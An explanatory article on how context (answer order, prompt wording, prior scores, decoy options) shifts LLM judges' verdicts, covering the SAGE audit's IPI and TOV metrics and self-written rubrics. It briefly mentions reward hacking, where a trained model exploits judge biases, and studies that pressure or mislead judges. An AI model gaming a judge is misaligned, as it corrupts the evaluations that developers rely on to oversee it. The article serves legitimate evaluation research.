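# Methods for reducing context-dependent bias in LLM-as-judge evaluation

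## What an LLM judge is and how context changes its verdicts

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, prompted or trained to grade text, usually from another language model. It reads a question with one or more answers and returns a score or picks the better answer, often with a short reason. Anything in the judge's prompt can affect the verdict, including details unrelated to the answers' quality. The same answer may win or lose depending on which answer appears beside it, which comes first, or what score an earlier grader gave it. Researchers have proposed various methods to reduce these shifts, such as having the judge write down its criteria before it sees any answer.

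The usual name for the practice, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a cheaper substitute for human chatbot raters, who are slow and expensive and often disagree with one another. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, score a text against a reference text, which helps little when a question has many good answers. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM judges as a way to get some of the flexibility of human judgment at the speed of a program.

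Developers use judges in benchmarks, where the judge grades a model's answers to a fixed set of open-ended questions, and in leaderboards, which turn many head-to-head verdicts into a ranking of models. In training, the verdict becomes the reward that the model learns to maximise. A judge can also select which of a finished model's candidate answers to a request the user sees. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that in training and answer selection, the candidates often come from a single model and closely resemble each other. The judge then has only small differences to go on, so even a slight influence from the context can decide the verdict. Training also risks what *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes as reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's biases without improving its answers.

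### Pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why bread goes stale and what to do about it. Answer A reads: "Starch in the crumb recrystallises as the loaf ages. Freeze whatever you won't eat within two days." Answer B reads: "Bread goes stale because it dries out. Keep it in a closed bag, cut slices only as you need them, freeze half the loaf, and warm old slices in the oven." Reasonable people could prefer either answer, because A has the main cause right (bread goes stale even in a sealed bag) but gives only one tip, while B explains the cause poorly but gives four good tips.

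In pairwise comparison the judge sees both answers and names the better, or a tie. A minimal prompt would be:

> Below are a question and two answers, 1 and 2. Decide which answer helps the person more. Reply "1", "2" or "tie".

In pointwise scoring the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a number:

> Below are a question and an answer. Rate how much the answer helps the person, from 1 (useless) to 10 (excellent). Reply with the number only.

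Zheng and colleagues published longer prompts, which instruct the judge to weigh qualities such as accuracy and depth and to give a brief explanation before its verdict. The pairwise version also tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants.

Comparing every pair among n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 verdicts, so six answers need 15 comparisons but only six scores. But Zheng and colleagues caution that a judge giving scores may miss subtle differences between two answers, and they expect scores to fluctuate more than preferences when the judge model changes.

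*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes both formats with one formula, R = P(X, C), where X is the set of answers, C is the evaluation context, P is the judge and R is the verdict. The judgment is pointwise if X contains one answer, pairwise if it contains two, and listwise if it contains three or more, in which case the judge ranks them or picks the best. The context C includes the instructions, any criteria or worked examples, and the conversation history.

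C often includes a rubric, a written list of criteria for judging the answers. For the bread question, it might require a good answer to name the real cause, give at least two workable tips and use plain words. Some rubrics also define score levels. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), for example, divides a scale from 0 to 5 into bands from "unacceptable" to "excellent" and treats 4 as the threshold for accepting an answer. Either a person or the judge model itself can write the rubric.

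### Five sources of context dependence

Context-dependent bias is a change in a judge's verdict caused by something irrelevant in an answer's surroundings, while the answer itself stays the same word for word. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple test for bias in general, which involves running the judge on a prompt, changing one irrelevant thing, and running it again to see whether the result differs. Some of the paper's changes alter an answer, for example by padding it to make it longer, so they don't test for context-dependent bias.

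A judge can give different verdicts on two runs of an identical prompt, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of reworded judge prompts, notes that raw disagreement mixes the effect of the new wording with this random variation. A fair test therefore also has to rerun the unchanged prompt to measure how often the verdict changes by chance.

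Given the pairwise prompt above, with A first, a judge might choose A because A explains the cause correctly. Five kinds of change could reverse that verdict or make it meaningless.

**The rival answer.** A comparison depends on both answers, but the standard should stay the same from pair to pair. A third answer, C, gives two tips and does not explain the cause at all. The judge prefers B to C and C to A, each time because the preferred answer has more tips. But it preferred A to B for the explanation, so no ranking of the three fits its verdicts. They violate transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) is about violations of this kind. Counting tips throughout would have produced the order B, C, A, while going by the explanation throughout would have put A first and B last, because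 B gives the wrong cause. Feng and colleagues call this switching of criteria between pairs "situational preference".

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that setting two answers side by side magnifies differences in tone or style that are irrelevant to the criterion in the instructions. An answer might get the same helpfulness score as a more assertive version of itself when the judge reads each alone, but lose to that version when the judge reads them together.

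When B appears first and A second, with nothing else changed, the judge picks B. This is position bias, a tendency to favor whichever answer occupies a certain place in the prompt. The judge's written reasons do little to expose it, since the judge may praise A's chemistry in one run and B's practical advice in the next, and either reason looks sensible on its own.

**The wording of the instructions.** A judge might choose answer A when told "Decide which answer helps the person more" but answer B when told "Pick the more helpful of the two answers", even though the request is the same. *JudgeSense* calls two such instructions a prompt-paraphrase pair and concludes that a judge which flips between them is partly measuring the phrasing. The rewordings in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) differ in the role assigned to the judge, the syntax of the instruction and the output specification,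 among other things. Where the instructions contain a long policy, its layout matters too. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) study judges that decide whether an AI agent has broken a written safety policy, and one of their rewrites only moves the exceptions from the individual rules into a section at the front.

**Information around the answers.** Now a note above answer A shows a score of 4 out of 10 from an earlier grader, and the judge switches to B. Such notes can end up in real prompts because many systems send a draft back for revision when its score falls below a threshold, and the new draft can return to the judge with the old score still attached. Kapetanovic and colleagues imitate this with a short block of text containing the attempt number, a statement that the answer is a revision, and a prior score. When the earlier score pulls the new one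 toward it, the effect is called anchoring, a term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described how an arbitrary number can shift people's estimates toward it.

The judge can also be told the consequences of its verdict, which have no bearing on the quality of the answer. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) add a single sentence to the judge's instructions, saying for example that low scores will lead to the evaluated model being retrained or permanently shut down.

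Context can also come from a conversation. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) studies judges that see messages from other AI agents. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) examines what happens when someone keeps talking to the judge after its verdict while the answers stay fixed. In a setup from *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), the experimenter tells the judge that it preferred the answer it had actually rejected, and asks it to elaborate. In the bread case, where the judge chose A, the experimenter would ask it to say more about why B was stronger.

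**Extra options.** Suppose the judge must pick the best of A, B and a third answer, D, which repeats B's mistaken explanation and three of its four tips. D is worse than B in one respect and better in none, so nobody should choose it, but it still has more tips than A. The judge chose A over B when they were the only options, but with D added it chooses B. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) calls this pattern the decoy effect and notes that no fixed ranking of the answers can produce it. Extra options that are not decoys can also change the verdict. Tripathi and colleagues test whether the preference between two answers reverses when they replace one unrelated third answer with another. They keep the first two answers in the same order so that position cannot explain a reversal.

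### Shifts that a judge ought to make

Some changes in context should change the verdict. For example, if the prompt adds that the person asking is eight years old and must be able to follow the answer, A fails that requirement because it mentions recrystallising starch. A judge that had preferred A should then switch to B, because it is now being asked a different question about the same answers.

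Weng and colleagues test this in two ways. Verdicts should stay the same when the policy's wording changes but its meaning doesn't, and they should move in the expected direction when the policy becomes stricter or more lenient. Both parts are necessary because a judge that ignored the policy entirely would pass the first but fail the second.

Distinguishing a rewording from a change in meaning takes some care. Replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" preserves a rule's meaning, but replacing it with "should avoid" weakens the rule. Two policies can also list the same risks but call for different verdicts on a borderline case if one presumes an action unsafe until shown to be safe and the other presumes the opposite. Weng and colleagues therefore had three people check each pair of policies for differences in force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and threshold before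 counting the pair as equivalent. They also separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. A judge fails if a rewording alone changes its verdict on a clear case, but some variation is understandable where informed people disagree.

Information around the answers is the hardest to sort. A reference solution helps a judge establish what is correct, so the judge should use it. An earlier score from a careful grader might also carry real information, and Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that seeing earlier scores can sometimes improve calibration among human raters. In their own experiment, they draw the prior scores at random, so the scores carry no information about the answer. Earlier scores in a working system may be informative, so whether the judge should see them depends on whether the system needs an independent opinion from it.

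### Consistency and accuracy

Consistency is a judge's agreement with itself when only irrelevant things change. Accuracy is the agreement of its verdicts with a known correct answer or a trusted human label. Suppose a panel of bakers has settled that A is the better answer, and a benchmark happens to show A first:

- Judge 1 picks B in both orders, so it is perfectly consistent and always wrong.
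- Judge 2 picks whichever answer comes first, so the benchmark counts it as right, and reversing the order reverses its verdict.

Running the benchmark in both orders would reveal that Judge 2's verdicts depend on the order of the answers. When the verdict on a pair changes, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. If this happens on a share f of the pairs, accuracy over both orders cannot exceed 1 − f/2, so a judge that flips on 40% of pairs is right at most 80% of the time. A judge that never flips can still be wrong on any number of pairs. Zheng and colleagues also warned in 2023 that high consistency may not imply high accuracy.

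Judge 1 might simply prefer longer answers regardless of their quality, which is called length bias or verbosity bias. This is a fixed bias. It can push every verdict the same way whatever the context, so even a perfectly consistent judge can have it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes style bias as rewarding a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs over those of other models.

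### Views behind the methods

The methods for reducing context-dependent bias rest on different views of its cause. Feng and colleagues think that a judge without explicit criteria applies different ones to different pairs, so it should write a rubric once for each question and keep to it. Others think that criteria written without seeing the answers are too general to separate two good ones, so the judge should derive them from the differences between the answers. Tripathi and colleagues and *The Comparative Trap* (2024) attribute much of the bias to direct comparison, which is a reason to score or at least analyse each answer separately first. People who remove old scores and similar notes from the prompt assume that a language model cannot reliably ignore what it has read. Repeating the judgment makes sense if each verdict is a noisy measurement whose errors partly cancel across orders,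 wordings and judges. Further training and longer reasoning make sense if verdicts are unstable because the judge lacks skill.

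## How inconsistency in a judge is measured

In order reversal, the simplest test for context-dependent bias, the tester shows the judge the same two answers in both orders and checks whether the same one wins. The test requires no known correct answer. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues built an audit on this idea called SAGE (Self-Assessing Gauge for Evaluators). They wanted to avoid human labels, which they consider unreliable, citing two datasets in which human raters agreed with each other only 66% and 63% of the time.

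### The SAGE audit

SAGE's 650 questions come from RewardBench2, a benchmark with known preference labels, and from WildChat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each question has two sets of six answers. In the easy set, six models wrote the answers, from Gemini-2.5-Pro down to the tiny Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so quality varies widely. In the hard set, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six. The easy set resembles the comparisons a judge makes for a leaderboard, and the hard set resembles those it makes in training or answer selection.

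Human annotators took an average of 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easy set and 10.4 minutes on the hard set. Feng and colleagues also had another model, Qwen3-235B, write a second version of the answers in the hard set. The judge they tested was about as inconsistent on these as on the originals, which suggests that the difficulty doesn't come from Gemini's writing style.

The judge sees each of the 15 pairs in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 per set, at a cost of under $7 with a cheap model. The judge explains its reasoning and then picks the first answer, the second answer or a tie. The prompt includes an explicit instruction to avoid position bias, so any order sensitivity SAGE finds occurs despite that instruction.

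### Two scores: IPI and TOV

Let y(i, j) be the verdict when answer i comes first and answer j second. It equals 1 if i wins, −1 if j wins and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge gives opposite numbers in the two orders, so that y(i, j) = −y(j, i). Intra-Pair Instability (IPI) is the share of pairs that fail this test. For n answers,

IPI = (number of pairs with y(i, j) ≠ −y(j, i)) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2).

A win in one order and a tie in the other counts as a failure, just like a full reversal.

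Weak Total Order Violation (TOV) compares the whole set of verdicts with every possible ranking of the answers, ties allowed. If r(i, j) is the verdict that a ranking r implies, then

TOV = the minimum, over all rankings r, of (number of ordered pairs with y(i, j) ≠ r(i, j)).

TOV is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking. It counts the verdicts for the two orders of each pair of answers separately, so a question with six answers has 30 verdicts. The published scores are averages over all questions, and a lower score means a more consistent judge.

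Three answers are enough to see how the scores behave. They form three pairs, which produce six verdicts.

- **A stable cycle.** The judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whatever the order. No verdict depends on the order, so IPI is 0. The ranking A, B, C fits everything except the preference for C over A, which appears once in each order, so TOV is 2.
- **Always the first answer.** All three pairs fail the reversal test, so IPI is 1. Any ranking without ties agrees with exactly one of the two verdicts on each pair, so TOV is 3.
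- **Always a tie.** Every verdict is 0, which fits a ranking with all three answers level. IPI and TOV are both 0, a perfect result for a judge that provides no information.

Ties can also make real judges look more consistent than they are. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark for AI finance agents, three judges compared pairs of finance questions to help sort them into easy, medium and hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict least often when the order of the questions changed, but it also called the most ties. A low IPI is easier to interpret alongside the judge's tie rate.

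### Scores for models and people

Feng and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose models, four of which appear below. For comparison, they had 20 graduate students judge a sample of 50 questions.

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.091 | 4.079 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.087 | 0.269 | 1.326 | 4.350 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.158 | 6.700 |
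| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.410 | 8.869 |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.239 | 6.523 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best overall scores on both sets, yet its verdicts were inconsistent on a quarter of the hard pairs. The paper's abstract also reports nearly a quarter for GPT-5, but the results section reports 44% for GPT-5-Chat. A judge that picked the winner by coin toss and never called a tie would score 0.5 on average.

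The human scores measure something different from the models' scores, although the two look similar. Feng and colleagues gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. Suppose one student always values a correct explanation of why bread goes stale and another always values practical tips. Each is consistent, but if they judge the same pair in opposite orders, the pair can count as inconsistent. The human IPI therefore mixes individual inconsistency with disagreement between people. A comparable test of models would give the two orders to two different judge models. Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard. Their data support this as far as disagreement between people goes, but how often one person would change their own verdict remains unknown.

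### How much of TOV is order sensitivity

TOV is meant to capture contradictions between pairs, such as the stable cycle above, but order sensitivity raises it too. In any ranking, if A is above B then B is below A, so r(i, j) always equals −r(j, i). When a pair fails the reversal test, its two verdicts break this rule, and at least one of them has to change whichever ranking one chooses. Each such pair therefore adds at least 1 to TOV. With 15 pairs per question,

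TOV ≥ 15 × IPI.

The same bound holds for the averages. On the hard set, the floor is 15 × 0.250 = 3.75 out of a TOV of 4.079 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and 6.54 out of 6.700 for GPT-5-Chat. Across all thirteen models, the floor makes up between 89% and 98% of TOV on this set. Feng and colleagues do not report these percentages, which are calculated from their published averages.

Most of the "global" score is therefore the same order sensitivity that IPI already measures. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the remainder is about 0.33 changes per question. A stable cycle counts as two changes, so this is equivalent to one such cycle in about six questions.

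The small remainder is some evidence against situational preference. If judges often switched criteria between pairs, one would expect many contradictions among the verdicts that survive reversal, and a small remainder suggests there are few. It doesn't refute the idea, though, because an order-sensitive pair can hide a contradiction. If a judge always picks whichever of A and B comes first, making the pair fit a ranking requires changing one verdict, whether the ranking puts A or B higher. A judge that picks the first answer in every pair has a TOV exactly at the floor, because it has no settled preferences that could contradict each other.

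People's verdicts left a larger remainder on the hard set, about 1.54 changes per question. This is probably another effect of dividing the work, since verdicts from people with different tastes may not fit a single ranking.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found a similar pattern with other judges and other texts. Six small models compared school reading passages for ease of understanding and student essays for quality. The share of three-text groups that formed a strict cycle rounded to zero for every judge. Most violations of transitivity had a milder form, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Their frequency had a correlation of 0.93 with the rate of order flips. Some of that correlation comes from the method, which treats a flipped pair as a tie.

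*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) does report strict cycles, in 0.8% to 4.1% of triples depending on the judge. The study compared the outputs of eight systems on each of 30 documents. Between a third and half of the documents had at least one cycle, though one cycle is a small fraction of the 56 triples that eight outputs form. An average over many questions can also hide a few on which the judge has no coherent ranking. On the worst document in this study, 30% of the triples that Mistral-Small judged were cycles.

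### Random variation between runs

Feng and colleagues estimated how many verdicts would change by chance if the order stayed the same. They ran a judge they don't name 20 times on each of 800 answer pairs and treated the most common verdict on each pair as its usual one. They concluded that a new verdict matches the usual one at least 97% of the time.

The reversal test uses two verdicts per pair. If each has at most a 3% chance of differing from its usual value, random variation can make at most about 6% of otherwise consistent pairs fail. That is far below Gemini-2.5-Pro's 25% failure rate on the hard set, but close to its 7.2% rate on the easy set. Differences of a few percentage points between good judges on easy material may therefore be mostly noise.

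The 3% is an average, though, and the noise varies widely between comparisons. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran Gemini-2.5-Pro ten times on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, set to zero. Two runs disagreed on 4.9% of all comparisons on average, but on about 40% of those where the verdict ever changed. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that the verdict changed on roughly one comparison in eight. If SAGE's hard set contains a larger share of these unstable pairs than the 800 in the repeat test, noise could explain more than 6% of its failures.

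Higher temperatures can also make a judge much noisier. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time at a temperature of 1. In SAGE, however, temperature made little difference. The IPI of Qwen3-4B on the hard set stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 as Feng and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. If random word choice caused many of its failures, IPI should have risen. Feng and colleagues also had two judges repeat the whole audit ten times, and their average scores hardly moved, but this is weaker evidence because an average over 9,750 pairs can stay the same while different pairs fail in each run.

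Rerunning the same prompt can't reveal a bias that acts the same way every time, so a highly repeatable judge can still depend on the order of the answers. In Ayyagari's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest of four judges, with a disagreement rate of 0.13% between runs on Arena-Hard. But *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that reversing the answers changed 12% of Haiku 4.5's verdicts on MT-Bench and 16% on JudgeBench, a benchmark whose items have objectively correct answers.

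### Which pairs flip, and in which direction

Flips are most common when the two answers are close in quality. Brocai and Becker could measure closeness directly because people had already rated the texts. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders on 96% of the pairs that people had rated furthest apart, but on only 66% of the closest pairs. Flips are also more common when the judge itself is less confident. In *FrontierFinance*, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flipped on 44% of the comparisons where it reported the smallest margin and on 5% where it reported the largest.

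An IPI score therefore reflects both the judge and the answers it compares. The same model can look reliable or unreliable depending on how many close pairs the tester includes, which helps explain why GPT-5-Chat's score tripled between SAGE's easy and hard sets.

IPI also doesn't measure the direction of the flips. A judge that usually favors the first answer and one that usually favors the second can have the same score. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts the two preferences separately for judges on SummEval, a dataset of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second position in 794 of its 908 order-sensitive cases and the first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 142 cases were split more evenly, with 68 favoring the second position and 38 the first.

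The direction of position bias can reverse from one task to another. When GPT-5.4 mini gave inconsistent verdicts on which reading passage was easier, it favored the first passage 97% of the time, according to Brocai and Becker. When it compared student essays, it favored the first essay in 3% of its inconsistent pairs. A correction that works on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

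### Newer judges

The models in SAGE date from 2025 or earlier. Several papers from 2026 include reversal tests of newer models, usually as a check within a larger project. Norman and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, with 17 judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) used two judges to compare research ideas on criteria such as novelty and feasibility. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on chatbot responses that contain advertising.

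| Judge | What it compared | Verdicts that changed with the order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MT-Bench; JudgeBench | 3.5%; 2.0% | Norman and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MT-Bench; JudgeBench | 3.8%; 2.2% | Norman and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | MT-Bench; JudgeBench | 11.4%; 10.5% | Norman and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Reading passages; student essays | 20%; 27% | Brocai and Becker |
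| GPT-5.6 Sol | Research ideas: novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness | At most 11% | *Distill, Debate, Discover* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Research ideas: novelty, feasibility, expected effectiveness | At most 20% | *Distill, Debate, Discover* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Research ideas: significance, clarity | 24–28% | *Distill, Debate, Discover* |
| Eight judges | Responses with advertising | 31% on average, 24% at best | *LLMAdBench* |

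The best results are much lower than anything in SAGE, but the materials differ too much to compare the results directly. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the models' extended reasoning, so their rates may differ from those in normal use.

How often a judge flips seems to depend on the task at least as much as on the judge's age. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the correct label about 96% of the time, which left few pairs that could flip. GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, flipped on 13% of comparisons in MT-Bench but 38% in JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than Opus 4.6, changed its verdict about a quarter of the time when judging the significance or clarity of research ideas, which have no answer key.

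## Writing the criteria before seeing the answers

Feng and colleagues think that judges are inconsistent largely because they have no stated standard. An instruction such as "Decide which answer helps the person more" leaves the judge to work out what counts as helping after it has seen both answers. They propose having the judge write a rubric from the question alone and apply that same rubric to every pair.

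### The case for fixing the standard first

Suppose an employer interviews two candidates, one with more experience and one with better qualifications, and only afterwards decides whether experience or qualifications matter more. The employer can then justify hiring either candidate, and the justification will look reasonable to anyone who sees only that decision. Writing down how much weight each gets before the interviews prevents this. The weights may still be poor, but the candidates had no influence on them, and the same weights apply to every candidate.

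A judge that writes its rubric before reading any answers can't tailor the criteria to favor one of them. Feng and colleagues argue that a robust judge should form its view of the question first, regardless of how the answers vary. Failing to do this is called situational preference.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, draw on educational testing and treat a judge's prompt as a measuring instrument, like an exam. A typo or a synonym leaves the instrument the same, but reordering rubric items or changing how the prompt frames the evaluation effectively creates a new one, which needs its own reliability check. By that reasoning, a judge that improvises its criteria changes instruments between measurements, so there would be little reason to expect its verdicts to be consistent with one another, even though each might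 be sensible on its own.

A person can also read a written rubric and correct it before the judge has compared any answers, and can trace a strange verdict to a particular item. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) adds that criteria fixed before any answer is seen can be used for scoring, ranking and training.

In 2023, Zeng and colleagues had the judge list what a good answer to the instruction should do before comparing the answers. They called these criteria self-generated metrics and tested them in the paper that introduced LLMBar, a benchmark of how well judges recognise the answer that follows an instruction. Sun and colleagues cite G-Eval, a judging method also from 2023, as the source of the self-written rubrics they tested, and describe the practice as increasingly common. But *Learning to Judge* (2026) points out that much of this research was based on the assumption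 that self-written rubrics lead to more consistent scores.

### The procedure step by step

Feng and colleagues print many of their prompts, but not the one for writing rubrics. Sun and colleagues do publish such a prompt, which they used as a baseline for their own method of learning criteria from past preferences. The judge receives only the question, with orders not to answer it and not to invent details about any answer. It then works through three steps:

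1. **Task parse.** Identify the type of task, the form the answer should take and any constraints the question states.
2. **Answer sketch.** Outline what a strong answer needs to cover and list the most likely ways to fail.
3. **Rubric.** Write four to seven items, each a question about the answer that someone could check independently of the others.

Each rubric item must be based on a stated requirement, an inferred requirement or a likely failure. The rubric must not reward length, polished formatting or ornate style unless the question asks for them. If the question has an objective answer, the rubric must not reveal the judge's guess at it. This last rule seems wise because a wrong guess would count against every correct answer. The judge outputs the finished items and one sentence about the expected form of the answer.

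A second prompt contains the question, the rubric and two answers. For each rubric item, the judge marks each answer pass or fail, names the better one and gives a reason. It then picks an overall winner without adding criteria of its own. This version doesn't allow ties. To follow Feng and colleagues' design, the tester uses the same rubric for every pair of answers to the question and shows each pair in both orders.

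### A worked example

Take the earlier question of why bread goes stale and what to do about it. The task parse finds two parts, an explanation and some practical advice, with no limits on length or format. The answer sketch says that a strong answer gives the cause and several ways to store or revive bread, and that likely failures include a wrong cause, too little advice and unexplained chemistry. The judge might then write this rubric:

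1. Does the answer give a correct cause of staling?
2. Does it give at least two practical tips?
3. Does it say what to do with bread that is already stale?
4. Does it avoid advice that speeds up staling, such as putting the loaf in the fridge?
5. Could someone who knows no chemistry follow it?

Answer A explained that starch recrystallises and advised freezing the bread. Answer B gave drying out as the cause and offered four tips, including warming old slices in the oven. Answer C had two tips and no explanation. It might read, "Keep the loaf in a bread box, and store it cut side down." The judge compares A with B, then A with C.

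| Item | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct cause | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 2. Two tips | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 3. Stale bread | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 4. No harmful advice | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 5. No chemistry needed | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| **Passes** | **2** | **4** | **2** | **3** |

B beats A by 4 to 2, and C beats A by 3 to 2. If B and C keep their marks when the judge compares them with each other, B wins by 4 to 3. The verdicts now fit the ranking B, C, A instead of forming the earlier cycle, because A's explanation is worth one item out of five in every comparison.

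A rubric written before seeing the answers can still be consistently bad. One item out of five may not be the right weight, for example, and a panel of bakers might object that the winning answer gets the cause wrong.

### Where context can still get in

If an answer's marks never depend on the answer beside it, counting passes gives each answer a single total. The verdicts must then fit one ranking and stay the same when the order of the answers is reversed, so IPI and TOV are both 0. But a judge that reads two answers together may mark the same answer differently in different pairs. A's word "recrystallises" looks like jargon next to B's plain advice, but might look harmless next to an answer about amylopectin and glass transition temperatures. If A passed item 5 in the second pair, the count would be 3 to 3.

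The judge's overall verdict can also conflict with its marks on individual rubric items, because Sun and colleagues' prompt lets the judge choose the winner itself. In one case they describe, the judge compared two Python answers using a rubric written by people. The answers tied on the first six items and one did slightly better on the seventh, yet the judge chose the other. A short program could pick the winner by counting passes instead, but someone would first have to decide whether all items count equally.

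A subtler problem arises when the verdict goes to the answer that is better on the most items. Say a rubric has three items, and the judge ranks answers P, Q and R the same way on each item every time:

- On accuracy, the order is P, Q, R.
- On practical advice, it is Q, R, P.
- On clarity, it is R, P, Q.

Answer P beats Q on accuracy and clarity, Q beats R on accuracy and advice, and R beats P on advice and clarity. If the answer that wins on more criteria wins each pair, the result is a cycle, even though the criteria stay the same and the judge's rankings on each one are consistent. This is the Condorcet paradox from majority voting. Comparing total passes or points avoids it, because an answer's total doesn't depend on which answer it is compared with.

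### The added cost

Writing a rubric adds one call to the 30 that SAGE makes for each question, or about 3%. The rubric also lengthens every comparison prompt. Feng and colleagues report an average input of 1,911 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the hard set, and seven items of 15 words each would add roughly 140 tokens, or 7%. Marking every item can also make the judge's replies much longer, which may well take more computation than writing the rubric and including it in the prompts.

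The overhead of writing the criteria first matters more when they are used for only a few comparisons. Judging a single pair, for example, takes two calls instead of one.

### What rubrics changed in SAGE

Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question. They report that this reduced IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%, and conclude that current judges show "extreme situational preferences" that explicit rubrics can substantially reduce.

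A chart of results on the hard set shows the absolute scores alongside those of three runs without rubrics, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The last column below is calculated from these scores by subtracting 15 × IPI from TOV. Since 15 × IPI is the minimum TOV that order sensitivity produces, the remainder is the contradictions that order sensitivity doesn't account for.

| Run | IPI | TOV | TOV − 15 × IPI |
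|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.427 | 6.726 | 0.32 |
| Medium effort | 0.413 | 6.505 | 0.31 |
| High effort | 0.416 | 6.590 | 0.35 |
| Self-written rubrics | 0.358 | 5.988 | 0.62 |

The judge in the three effort runs was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Feng and colleagues don't name the judge in the rubric run, but it was probably the same model, since the published percentages match a comparison with its low-effort run. Compared with the medium- or high-effort run, the reduction would be 13–14% for IPI and 8–9% for TOV. The rest of this analysis assumes that the rubric run used gpt-oss-120b at low effort. If it used another judge or setting, that change, rather than the rubrics, could explain the differences in the table.

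On that assumption, the improvement in IPI is real. The rubrics lowered IPI by 0.069, while its standard deviation was below 0.003 in the ten repeated audits of two other judges. But even with rubrics, the judge was inconsistent on 36% of pairs, compared with 25% for Gemini-2.5-Pro without rubrics. So either situational preference causes a fairly small part of the inconsistency, or a self-written rubric still leaves the judge plenty of room to improvise.

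### Is situational preference the explanation?

The drop in IPI is weaker evidence for situational preference than it appears. The hypothesis is that a judge changes its criteria from one answer pair to another, but IPI compares two verdicts on the same pair. A judge could use one standard for A and B and a different one for B and C, and still have a perfect IPI.

The hypothesis explains order flips only if the judge's criteria also depend on which answer it reads first. This is plausible, since a judge might start thinking about explanations if it reads A first and counting tips if it reads B first. A rubric would help in both cases, but it could also reduce a simple preference for the first or second position by making the judge check specific items, even if the judge's criteria were already stable.

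Contradictions between pairs test more directly whether rubrics stop the judge from switching standards. If rubrics do, the last column of the table should fall, but it rises from 0.32 to 0.62. About one fewer pair per question failed the reversal test (5.4 out of 15, down from 6.4). That alone would have lowered TOV by 1.04, but the rise in contradictions limited the drop to 0.74. Random variation is unlikely to explain the difference, because the standard deviation of TOV in the repeated audits was at most about 0.04.

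Order flips can hide existing contradictions, so the rise doesn't prove that rubrics created new ones. Suppose the judge prefers B to C and C to A in both orders, but its verdict on A and B depends on the order. If a rubric makes A win in both orders, the flip disappears, but the three preferences now form a stable cycle and TOV rises from 1 to 2.

This may explain some of the rise, but results from other judges in SAGE suggest it doesn't explain all of it. Qwen3-235B flipped on 33% of hard pairs, slightly fewer than the judge with rubrics, but its remainder was only 0.22. Gemini-2.5-Pro flipped even less often, and its remainder was 0.33. Of the thirteen judges, only Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.1 had remainders above 0.62. The comparison is loose because these are different models, but it shows that judges with fewer flips don't always have a remainder as large as the one with rubrics.

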